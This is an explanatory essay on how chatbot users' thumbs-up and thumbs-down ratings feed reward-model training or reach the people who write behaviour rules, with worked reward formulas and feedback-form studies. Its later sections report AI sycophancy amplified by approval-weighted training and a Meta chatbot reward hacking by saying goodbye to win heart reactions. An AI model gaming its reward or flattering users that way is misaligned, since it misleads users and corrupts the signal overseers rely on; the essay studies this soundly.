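# User feedback as training signal and as objection to AI behaviour rules

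## Two places a user's objection can go

Companies that build AI chatbots write behaviour rules, which are general instructions about how their models should act. These might include refusing to help build a bomb or avoiding flattery. A user who thinks a rule is wrong can most easily show it by pressing the thumbs-down button under an answer. The company can use that rating in training, where it slightly changes the model's future behaviour. Or the company can take a complaint to the people who wrote the rule and ask whether they still stand by it. A complaint that goes to one of these places may never reach the other.

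### The rules and their authors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its behaviour rules in the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. The company announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the five values around which OpenAI has now arranged it: faithfulness to human intent, reduction of harm, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care. OpenAI's own staff write the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final wording.

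Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and lists several Claude models as contributors. Anthropic uses the text directly in training, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) mentions synthetic training data and the ranking of responses as examples.

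In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's document as a set of rules of action and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic does keep some flat prohibitions, such as the one on help with bioweapons, but Azar describes the general movement as away from rigid rules and towards reasoning from principles. This difference probably matters in practice to a user with an objection, because a rule is easier to identify and call wrong than a trait.

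OpenAI's rules also vary in how easily they can be changed. Nobody outside the company can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid things. The rest are defaults that a user or an app developer can change, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concedes that these "will not work for all users and contexts". Some defaults can change without a request. For example, the model can pick up a casual tone from a user who writes casually. But a user who wants the model to depart from truthfulness or objectivity has to ask explicitly, because OpenAI says such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

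The revision of October 2026 widened this gap. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the form of an answer should suit each user and that users' comments and context show what suits them. It kept the requirement to be objective. A user can still request a particular viewpoint, Infobae reports, but the model should not infer that request from a guess about what the person would like to hear. Users' reactions can therefore change how the model phrases an answer, but it should depart from objectivity only when a user openly asks. These rules cover the model's behaviour within a conversation. Whether OpenAI's training methods respect the same distinction is a separate and important question.

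### Three users and one neutral answer

Suppose a developer's rule is that, on a contested moral question, the model should set out the main positions fairly and should not say which is right. The rule is invented, but it resembles the objectivity default in the Model Spec, which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as "Assume an objective point of view".

Three people ask the model whether the law should let terminally ill patients have a doctor's help to die. Each gets much the same reply, which gives the arguments for and against but no verdict. All three press thumbs-down.

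Ruth thinks the question is about rights. She objects that when a model presents a right and its denial as two reasonable opinions, it has already helped the people who deny the right. She would say the same about a balanced answer on any other question of rights. Carol, who supports a change in the law, and Dennis, who opposes it, each wanted the model to agree with them.

Only Ruth objects to the rule itself, by claiming that it is mistaken. Carol may have no view about the rule. She would be satisfied if the model took her side, and she might be glad of its neutrality when Dennis is asking.

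Ruth could be wrong. The developer might reply that people disagree about which questions are questions of rights. Dennis may well believe that a right to life is at stake, and a model would have to rule on that before it could take sides. OpenAI gives roughly this reason for not training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society. Doing so would mean that OpenAI was "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Ruth could answer that declining to take sides on a right also adjudicates something. It is not clear who is right, but somebody has to read Ruth's reason before they can weigh it against the developer's.

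### What a complaint can be about

Complaints about a chatbot have three possible targets, and the same neutral answer can illustrate them all.

A user may object to this answer because it contains a factual error, such as the wrong date for Oregon's assisted-dying law. The user is right to complain, and the model should be more accurate, but the error is no reason to reconsider whether the model should be neutral.

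A user may object to how the model applied the rule in a particular case. Say a student asks for the opening speech for one side of a school debate, and the model insists on giving both sides. OpenAI allows users to ask explicitly for a perspective, so under a rule like OpenAI's the model has made a mistake, and the student is asking it to follow the rule properly. In an example OpenAI publishes, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first dwells on the need to justify such a company ethically, so a thumbs-down on that response would be consistent with the rule.

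A user may instead object to the rule itself, as Ruth does. In her case, the model did what its developer intended. Training the model to follow the rule more reliably is the right fix for the student's complaint, but it makes Ruth's situation worse.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell which of these has happened. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully match the Model Spec and gives several reasons: training can lag behind revisions to the text, training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the text, real use produces cases that no training covers, and a model can apply what it learned to new situations in unplanned ways. One purpose of publishing the rules is to let people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Even then, when behaviour and text differ, OpenAI may correct either one.

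Many thumbs-downs are responses to ordinary failures, such as code that did not run, an answer that was three times too long, or a misread question, rather than objections to a rule. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which is a sensible way to read it in these cases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe similar changes. A March 2026 update cut down on unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing, and OpenAI said that it directly reflected user feedback, without saying how the feedback had entered the process. A May 2026 update produced fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. Users who complain about bullet points want fewer of them, not a reasoned reply, and deliberating over each such complaint would waste everyone's time.

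The difficulty is that Ruth presses the same button as the person who is tired of bullet points.

### The route through training

A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that they use reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a great many prompts, and each answer receives a score. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones and less likely to produce answers like the low-scoring ones.

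People cannot score all those answers by hand, so developers build a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would rate an answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the usual method: human raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, an algorithm learns from those choices to predict ratings for other responses, and the developer uses the predictions to train the chatbot. Feedback from ordinary users can also help train the reward model. When developing GPT-4, OpenAI took feedback on non-factual answers that people had submitted through ChatGPT, added further comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. This is the training route at its best, since the users who flagged those errors presumably wanted fewer of them, and the resulting model made fewer.

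Users' approval is only one ingredient of the score. OpenAI lists several questions that it tries to reflect in its reward signals, among them whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, whether they are in line with the Model Spec and whether users like them. Most of the time these point the same way. On the neutral answer about assisted dying they do not: the answer complies with the rule, and Ruth, Carol and Dennis all dislike it. What the model learns then depends on how heavily the developer weights each signal. If approval counts for enough, the model will move away from neutrality although nobody has touched the text of the rule. (OpenAI met a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update, trained partly on thumbs data, that had made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please.)

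People at OpenAI also see ratings in aggregate. Before a launch, the company tests a new model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Staff then decide whether to release that version of the product, but they cannot learn from the totals that Ruth thinks neutrality is partisan.

### The route to the people who write the rules

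The other route leads to policy review, where the people responsible for a behaviour rule decide whether to keep, change or drop it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes the February 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec partly to external feedback. Later that year, OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the Spec and that OpenAI adopted changes where they did not. The following month's release notes mention several improvements that came out of this exercise. OpenAI's list of what usually prompts it to revise the Spec begins with public issues and feedback, which it says arrive through feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input.

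These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own conduct, and a survey that finds broad agreement with its sponsor's document deserves some caution. Still, they show that outsiders can get a rule changed without involving a reward model. OpenAI's account does not explain how a thumbs-down would enter that process. The survey participants were asked how they thought a model should behave, but Ruth was not. If she wrote a public critique or found a form, she would be engaging in contestation, which means putting an objection, with reasons, to someone who can change the rule and owes her a response. It is doubtful that she has done this by pressing a button, even if she believes she has.

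A company could use both routes for the same complaint, training on the rating and passing Ruth's comment, if she typed one, to the people who wrote the rule. Nothing technical prevents this. But training can process ratings in bulk, while review needs a person to notice that a complaint concerns a rule and then think about it, so companies will always be tempted to rely on training instead.

Suppose it does, and a later version of the model leans towards whichever side the user appears to favour. Carol and Dennis both get what they wanted. If the model guesses Ruth's sympathies, she gets an answer that affirms the right she cares about, and perhaps she presses thumbs-up. But the same model will tell Dennis that no such right exists, which by Ruth's own argument is hardly better. The published rule hasn't changed, and nobody has considered whether neutrality about rights is partisan.

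Suppose instead that the people who wrote the rule read Ruth's argument, disagree with it, and publish their reasons for keeping the rule. The model behaves exactly as it did before, but Ruth knows why they kept the rule and can tell them where she thinks their reasons fail.

One could argue that only the behaviour matters. Most people who dislike something about a product want it fixed and don't care to hear from the manufacturer. If training had made the model better in Ruth's view, a letter from the company might add little. But if nobody decided on the change, nobody has promised to keep it. The next round of ratings could reverse it, and a user who valued the old neutrality would have no decision to argue with. It remains an open question what happens to Ruth's objection once it becomes a rating, and whether she has lost anything she was entitled to if the model's behaviour changes but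 nobody answers her.

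## What a feedback button records and what it leaves out

Ruth, Carol and Dennis each press thumbs-down under the same balanced answer about assisted dying. What the company can learn depends on the form that opens after the click, what the company keeps, and who looks at it.

### What users can enter

When Cooper and Zafiroglu studied ChatGPT in May 2023, pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button opened a window with a text box and a few checkboxes. The checkboxes followed a common standard among AI developers, that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. A user who asked ChatGPT to try again could also mark the second answer as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, OpenAI had put a list of reasons where the text box had been, and ChatGPT sometimes showed users two answers and asked which they preferred.

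When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it ran a competition in which people described risks and harms in their own words on a web form. Winners received $500 in credits, and the competition closed at the end of that year. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the feedback options narrowed from that form to the text window and then to single buttons as OpenAI moved towards feedback it could easily process.

Other companies' forms look similar. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several of eBay's own, and found feedback forms in 32 of them. They then had 24 eBay employees assess some of the forms, and tested their own prototype on 13 eBay customers. The usual design was a pair of thumbs, often followed by a list of reasons, a text box or both. The lists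 always covered answer quality, such as relevance, accuracy and tone. They only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put these in a submenu or on a separate reporting form. Some labels, such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", were hard to understand, and the employees struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".

The customers also disagreed about what they were rating. Some thought the thumbs rated the text the AI had just produced, and others thought they rated the whole feature. Ruth has the same problem. She dislikes this answer only because she dislikes how the model handles every question of this kind. When the researchers gave people a more serious scenario, such as a harmful answer, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it, because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. So the people with the most serious complaints may be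 among those who don't press the button.

There are reasons to be careful with this study. eBay funded it, employs two of its authors, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The researchers chose popular, free, English-language products to find design problems and did not try to measure how common those problems are. A shopping site is also an unlikely place to find disputes about moral neutrality. But the gaps the researchers found are in products that a great many people use.

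### What people use the form for

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, recruiting some through social media and developer forums and others through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of these users, 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 62.9% had rated a regenerated answer and 29.0% had written a comment. The people who wrote comments also did so less regularly than people pressed the thumbs buttons.

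The 152 people who had written comments could choose several motives for their most recent one, and the researchers gave extra weight to the main motive. Contributing to AI development scored 159, reporting a technical problem scored 74, and expressing a social or ethical concern scored 32, the lowest score apart from "other". Only 17 of the 152 (11.2%) reported any follow-up from OpenAI, although 15 of them were satisfied with it. Nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reasons for writing, as one would expect from people who had no way to find out.

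Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design of the form explains much of this pattern. Each person rates an answer alone and cannot revise the rating later. The form makes it easy to comment quickly on performance, but users cannot discuss a problem with each other or submit a view as a group. If a patients' association had agreed on a criticism of how ChatGPT discusses assisted dying, its members could only have submitted feedback individually. About a fifth of the respondents had commented on ChatGPT elsewhere, mostly on social media, and ten people had contacted OpenAI directly, for instance by email. The researchers could not tell whether the public discussions affected development.

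I'd expect many readers to object that people mostly complain about performance because they mostly care about performance.

 

Someone who uses a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet has no ethical concern to report. The survey cannot settle this, because Cooper and Zafiroglu did not compare ChatGPT's form with a different one. They also warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT users. More than three quarters were under 35, 63.1% were men and 41.0% had used AI or data science tools before. The absence of some people from the pool of ratings is a separate problem. The researchers had no access to the feedback itself and relied on what people remembered. The percentages are now out of date, but the basic design of thumbs, reasons and a text box remains.

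### What the company keeps

ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* makes an exception for feedback. If someone who has opted out presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, "the entire conversation associated with that feedback may be used to train our models". OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default.

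Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also treats feedback separately from the setting that lets the company train on a user's chats. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback for research, for studying user behaviour and for training. It first removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reads Anthropic's consumer terms as allowing training on rated conversations even when the user has opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?*, pressing either button in its commercial products also lets the company train on the chat.

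Users may not know what happens to their feedback when they click. ChatGPT's feedback form has a notice that OpenAI may train on the current chat, but most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of what data went with a rating, who would see it or how the company would use it. Where there was a notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked on a thumb, and in some cases after the rating had been sent.

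Suppose Ruth asked about assisted dying because her father is ill, and she described his diagnosis earlier in the conversation. She has opted out of training, but if she presses thumbs-down to show she dislikes the model's neutrality, she also releases what she wrote about her father. She might reasonably withhold her opinion of the rule to keep that private.

The company has a good reason to collect the conversation along with the rating, because a rating is useless without the answer it refers to, and an answer often makes no sense without the messages before it. Most of the eBay customers thought this context would help the company fix the problem, and it does when the problem is a factual error or a misread question. But the company doesn't need to know her father's diagnosis to consider Ruth's objection to the rule.

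### Who reads it

Companies pay some of the readers to judge answers. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, relaying an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media, describes an OpenAI project in which reviewers read users' requests, work out what each user wanted, and score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells them to watch for excessive flattery, mechanical prose, unsuitable emoji, and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as a human with feelings. One reviewer in North America, who earned more than $50 an hour, said the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. OpenAI says it filters out identifying details before reviewers see a conversation. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, for users who have allowed it to use their data.

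It is unclear how often these reviewers see conversations that users have rated. If one saw Ruth's, their job would be to score the answer by the company's guidelines. A neutral answer that followed the guidelines ought to score well, however much Ruth disliked it, and a reviewer who privately agreed with her would have no obvious reason to mark it down. Her objection needs to reach someone who can change the guidelines, which is not these reviewers' job.

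### A complaint as a gift

OpenAI's terms of use allow the company to use feedback "without restriction or compensation to you". Its *Europe Terms of Use* are narrower: they allow OpenAI to use feedback to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services, also without payment.

Companies want such clauses to avoid claims for payment when they build a feature that a user suggested. But they also make a complaint legally close to a gift of data, because OpenAI may use the complaint and its clause does not oblige it to consider the complaint or reply.

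It is fair to call most feedback a gift, such as a report of a factual error, because the user and the company want the same thing. Ruth's case is different because the company could use her feedback against her purpose. For example, the terms would allow it to collect conversations in which neutral answers annoyed people and use them to train the model to be neutral more tactfully. Ruth would then have helped strengthen the rule she wanted the company to drop.

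Terms of use set out what a company may do with feedback, and a company can still consider objections and reply to them. OpenAI apparently replied to a few of the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey. But the feedback clause doesn't require a reply, so a user who never receives one has no ground for complaint under it.

When Anthropic separates feedback from a user's ID, it protects people who have rated sensitive conversations but makes replying harder. Whoever later reads Ruth's comment presumably can't tell whom to answer. Frik and colleagues found the same conflict when they showed people a switch for withholding their user ID. Some saw the privacy benefit. Others wanted eBay to have their ID so that it could ask them questions, and a few assumed the switch was for requesting a follow-up.

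Frik and colleagues recommend a thank-you message explaining that the company may be unlikely to reply to individuals but will take their feedback seriously. This is probably the most that a company with a very large number of ratings can honestly offer, but no user can check whether the company keeps that promise.

A message to customer support can also become training data, since OpenAI may use support conversations to improve its models if the user has left training switched on. Support is still a better route for Ruth than the feedback button, because a member of staff might read her message and pass it on.

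### Three complaints and one label

Leave aside the comment box for a moment and consider the thumb alone. Ruth, Carol and Dennis asked the same question and got much the same answer. If we write *x* for the question and *y* for the answer, the company's record of each of them is

(*x*, *y*, thumbs-down).

The button produces identical records for Ruth, Carol and Dennis and leaves out their reasons. Ruth objects to the rule, while Carol and Dennis want opposite verdicts, so no single answer would satisfy all three.

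More ratings would give the company a better estimate of how many people dislike the answer, but would not show why they dislike it. If 300 people press thumbs-down, a hundred might agree with Ruth, a hundred with Carol and a hundred with Dennis, or 290 might be like Carol and hardly anyone might object to the rule. The company would see 300 thumbs-downs in both cases, and it would still be unable to tell the cases apart if it had 300,000.

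The people who wrote the rule would have an argument to consider if most of the 300 agreed with Ruth. But if most were like Carol, the company would have learned that many users want the model to agree with them, which is hardly an argument against neutrality.

Companies store more than the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the rest of the conversation can help explain the rating. If Carol mentioned earlier that she campaigns for a change in the law, the company could guess why a neutral answer disappointed her. Dennis may have revealed his views too. But the company can learn more from the conversation about which side a person is on than about what they think of the rule. Ruth and Carol might both sound like supporters of assisted dying, and someone who inferred their reasons from their sympathies would wrongly assume that Ruth had the same reasons as Carol.

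Ruth might also have argued with the model before she gave up and pressed the button. In that case the stored conversation contains her reason in her own words, and the company could find it if somebody read the conversation.

### Whether comments and categories repair this

Companies can ask people for their reasons, and many already do. If Ruth types "treating a right and its denial as equally reasonable takes a side", that distinguishes her feedback from Carol's and Dennis's.

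It does depend on Ruth writing the sentence, and people often find this difficult. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they correct chatbots. The interviews were mostly about what people type to the chatbot during a task, rather than feedback forms, but some of the obstacles are likely to be the same. Several participants said that they found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong, or that they knew what they wanted but couldn't find the words. Many repeated the request or started again. The less experienced users often gave up, and some of them had not known that they could give feedback.

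Sharma and colleagues also cite WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from about a million real ChatGPT conversations. Only 3.89% of the conversations contained any feedback, and much of it was as brief as "wrong".

Better interface design can improve the feedback users give. Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers to feedback: users and chatbots lose track of the shared goal, and users struggle to check answers, struggle to put problems into words, and give too little detail. They built FeedbackGPT, an interface with six aids for overcoming these barriers, and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more and higher-quality feedback with FeedbackGPT.

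Drawing on research about teaching, Sharma and colleagues count feedback as high quality if it refers to the goal of the task, is specific about what to change, is clear, and continues as the work develops. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants help with an essay or code. Ruth's sentence is clear, but it is about what the model should do for everyone. If an interface designed to make her more specific asked what the answer should have said, she would reply that it should have affirmed the right, and her feedback would then look exactly like Carol's.

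Lists of reasons have a different weakness, because people can choose the same word and mean opposite things. If the form offers "bias", Ruth might choose it because she thinks neutrality favours people who deny a right to assisted dying. Dennis might choose it because he thinks the answer made assisted dying sound respectable. A developer who saw many complaints about bias would probably try to make the answer more balanced, which is the opposite of what Ruth wants.

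A company could easily add an option such as "I disagree with how the model is meant to behave", and it would probably record some objections that now get lost. But Carol might tick it too, and many users cannot tell whether an answer followed a rule or broke one. Similarly, participants in a study by Frik and colleagues had little confidence in using the options for reporting copyright or privacy violations, because they doubted they could judge whether an answer broke those laws.

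Frik and colleagues recommend merging categories, with a single option for potential legal, copyright or privacy issues. Another option would combine "offensive" and "biased", because the people who chose bias in their test had also chosen offensiveness. This is sensible for a shopping site, since a short list that people understand will collect more complaints than a long list that confuses them. But every merger puts more reasons under one label, which is also the problem with the thumb button. The researchers recognise that fixed categories can oversimplify what people have to say, and they recommend offering a text box whichever reason a person chooses.

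A text box is therefore the best of these repairs, provided that someone reads what people write in it. Software could first separate comments that seem to be about a rule from comments about bullet points. Someone with some responsibility for the rule would then have to read the comments about it. If the developer trains on the thumb rating and ignores the comment, Ruth's sentence makes no difference. Anthropic, for instance, keeps the data associated with a piece of feedback for five years, so an objection could be stored that long without anyone answering it.

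## How ratings become a reward and change a model's behaviour

Suppose the company ignores Ruth's comment and trains on her thumbs-down. Her rating then helps train a reward model, which predicts how users would react to other answers.

### Predicting a thumbs-up

This reward model is a classifier. It reads a conversation and an answer, and outputs a probability *p* that the user will press thumbs-up. Developers train it on past conversations where they already know what the user did. Each has a label *s*, which is 1 if the user pressed thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce its cross-entropy loss:

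loss = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the user pressed thumbs-up, only the first half of the loss formula matters. A classifier that predicted a 90% chance of that gets a loss of about 0.1, and one that predicted 10% gets a loss of 2.3. Because confident mistakes increase the loss so much, the classifier gets the lowest average loss by learning how often people approve of each sort of answer.

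Training may treat Ruth's thumbs-down the same as no rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For most user reactions, the team trained a classifier with the label 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it did not. For a thumbs-up classifier, the answer Ruth rated would be labelled 0, and so would an answer that somebody read without pressing anything. The team also built a thumbs-down classifier, but in the end it used only two classifiers: one for thumbs-up and one for whether the user carried on chatting.

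The classifier must also learn what the user was reacting to. When paid raters compare two answers to the same question, the difference between the answers explains their choice. But users rate single answers in unrelated conversations, and a thumbs-up might be due to the answer, the topic or something the model said earlier. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They removed one answer from each pair in a public dataset and trained a classifier on the rest. This classifier was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

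The result is fairly reassuring, but the surviving labels still came from raters who had compared two answers. Real users give a thumbs up or down without making that comparison, so the test probably understates the problem.

### Combining approval with the rule

Approval is only one of the scores that make up the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how OpenAI built a separate score for safety. The researchers broke their rules into simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that a refusal contains judgemental language. They used these statements to calculate a score for how well the answer followed the rules, and added it to the score from a reward model that measured only helpfulness.

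A developer could score neutrality on moral questions in the same way and combine it with predicted approval. In the simplest version, the total reward is

*R* = (1 − *w*) × rule score + *w* × predicted approval

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much approval counts. At *w* = 0 the model trains only on the rule, and at *w* = 1 only on approval. An engineer can change *w* without opening the document that contains the rule.

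### The penalty for drifting

If training did nothing except maximise *R*, the model would give the highest-scoring answer every time, including answers that score well only because the classifier is wrong about them. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average *R* − β × (distance from the starting model)

The usual measure of the distance between the new model and the old one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to give a particular answer, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

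This problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives:

new probability = old probability × exp(*R*/β) / *Z*

The old probability is the chance that the starting model gives a particular answer to a question, and the new probability is the chance after training. *R* is the reward for that answer. β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the model move further. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities of all the possible answers add up to 1. Since *Z* is the same for every answer to a question, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(*R*/β).

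*EXACT* (2026) gives a short proof. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so *R* − β log(new/old) must be equal for all answers. Rearranging this gives the formula.

With only two possible answers *Z* drops out, and the result is easier to use:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in *R* / β)

The formula assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every question separately, but in a real model, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that common training algorithms are designed to approximate the formula when run for long enough on a flexible enough model. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker penalty.) The formula is best used as a guide to the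 direction of a change and to what makes the change large.

### Changing the weight and leaving the rule alone

Suppose the model can respond to Carol's question about assisted dying only by declining to say who is right, as the rule requires, or by agreeing with her. The numbers in this example are invented. Before training, the model declines 90% of the time and agrees 10% of the time. The rule score is 0.2 higher for declining, predicted approval is 0.3 higher for agreeing, and β is 0.05.

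The advantage of agreeing, measured in *R*, is 0.3*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*), which is 0.05 at *w* = 0.5. Dividing this by β gives 1, so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(1), or about 2.7. The odds were 1 to 9 and become about 2.7 to 9, a probability of 23%.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Advantage of agreeing in *R* | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Chance of agreeing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
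| 0 | −0.20 | 0.018 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.7 | +0.15 | 20 | 69% |

The written rule is the same in every row. At *w* = 0.7, though, the model breaks it more often than it follows it.

At low values of *w*, approval does no visible damage. At *w* = 0.3, users' dislike of neutrality already lowers the reward for it, but the model still ends up more neutral than it began. The two scores cancel out at *w* = 0.4. Above that, the model becomes less neutral than it began, and small changes in *w* have large effects because the reward is in an exponent. A developer who saw no problem at 0.2 or 0.3 might reasonably expect 0.5 to be fine too.

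If the classifier predicts that Dennis would also rather hear agreement, the model will agree with him. By marking down a neutral answer, Ruth lowers the approval that the classifier predicts for neutral answers in general, including the one Dennis would have received. This slightly increases the chance that the model tells him there is no right to assisted dying.

The effect also depends on how the model behaved before training. If it had agreed with users only 1% of the time, *w* = 0.7 would raise that to 17% instead of 69%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the same rewards change a model's behaviour much less when it is already nearly certain how to behave. A developer can therefore protect a rule by training the model to follow it very reliably before adding any user approval to the reward.

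Repeated updates weaken that protection. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers training in which each round starts from the latest model and measures drift from it. In the ideal case, *k* rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by *k*. At *w* = 0.5, the invented model would go from 10% agreement to 23%, then 45%, then 69%. Three rounds at a moderate weight would do as much as one round at the high weight, without anyone having chosen the high weight. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score. On the true reward, which the reward model only estimates, restarting each round gave much better results than using a small β.

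Shapira and colleagues also worked out that training increases a behaviour when it is over-represented among the answers with high rewards. Under weak optimization, agreement rises if agreeing answers score better on average than corrections. Under strong optimization, a few extreme scores can dominate, so agreement can rise even when the typical agreeing answer scores worse. A developer who checked only the averages could miss this. In their experiments, such gaps in reward between agreeing answers and corrections were common, and they changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

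The paper is about models that endorse users' false beliefs. Its mathematics also applies to Carol's view on assisted dying, which is not false in the way a wrong date is, because the only requirement is that some answers earn more reward than others. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement, just large enough to stop it rising above its level before training. To use the penalty on moral questions, somebody would first have to decide that agreement should not rise there.

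### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a version of the Meta AI chatbot on real user reactions and tested it on the public. Users of Meta AI can press and hold on a message and leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

The researchers chose hearts after checking how several signals correlated with whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% better odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% worse odds. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot will tend both to leave hearts and to come back.

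The researchers assembled a million examples for the classifier, including enough messages with hearts to make up 10% of them. Given one message with a heart and one without, the classifier ranked the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It also scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users.

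Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, with reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements. At each step the chatbot wrote four answers, the reward model picked the best, and training moved the chatbot towards it, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

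The invented example adds three scores for the same answer, but Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts. The safety model scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the heart model scored answers to ordinary user prompts. The weights controlled how much each task counted in training.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
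| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means going from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. The researchers' 95% interval for the smaller gain of 9.7% runs from under 1% to nearly 19%, and it probably understates the uncertainty because it treats every prompt as independent, although many prompts come from the same person.

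By the researchers' calculation, helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero, but the direction is clear. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions. The paper's introduction says the gains came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too favourable a description of the version with the 28% gain.

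Users mostly got a more cheerful chatbot, with a more positive tone and more exclamation marks in its answers. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers found that the heart classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

### Learning to say goodbye

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot learned this pattern. When one user typed gibberish several times, the most heavily trained version said goodbye each time. Another user greeted the chatbot and received a high-scoring reply that said how nice it had been to chat. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the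 version that wasn't.

This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Meta wanted satisfied users, and a goodbye is a sign of satisfaction only if the user wanted to leave. Han and colleagues saw reward hacking at a weight of 0.3 but not at 0.1. The difference seems to be one of degree, since the use of "bye" had already nearly tripled at the lower weight.

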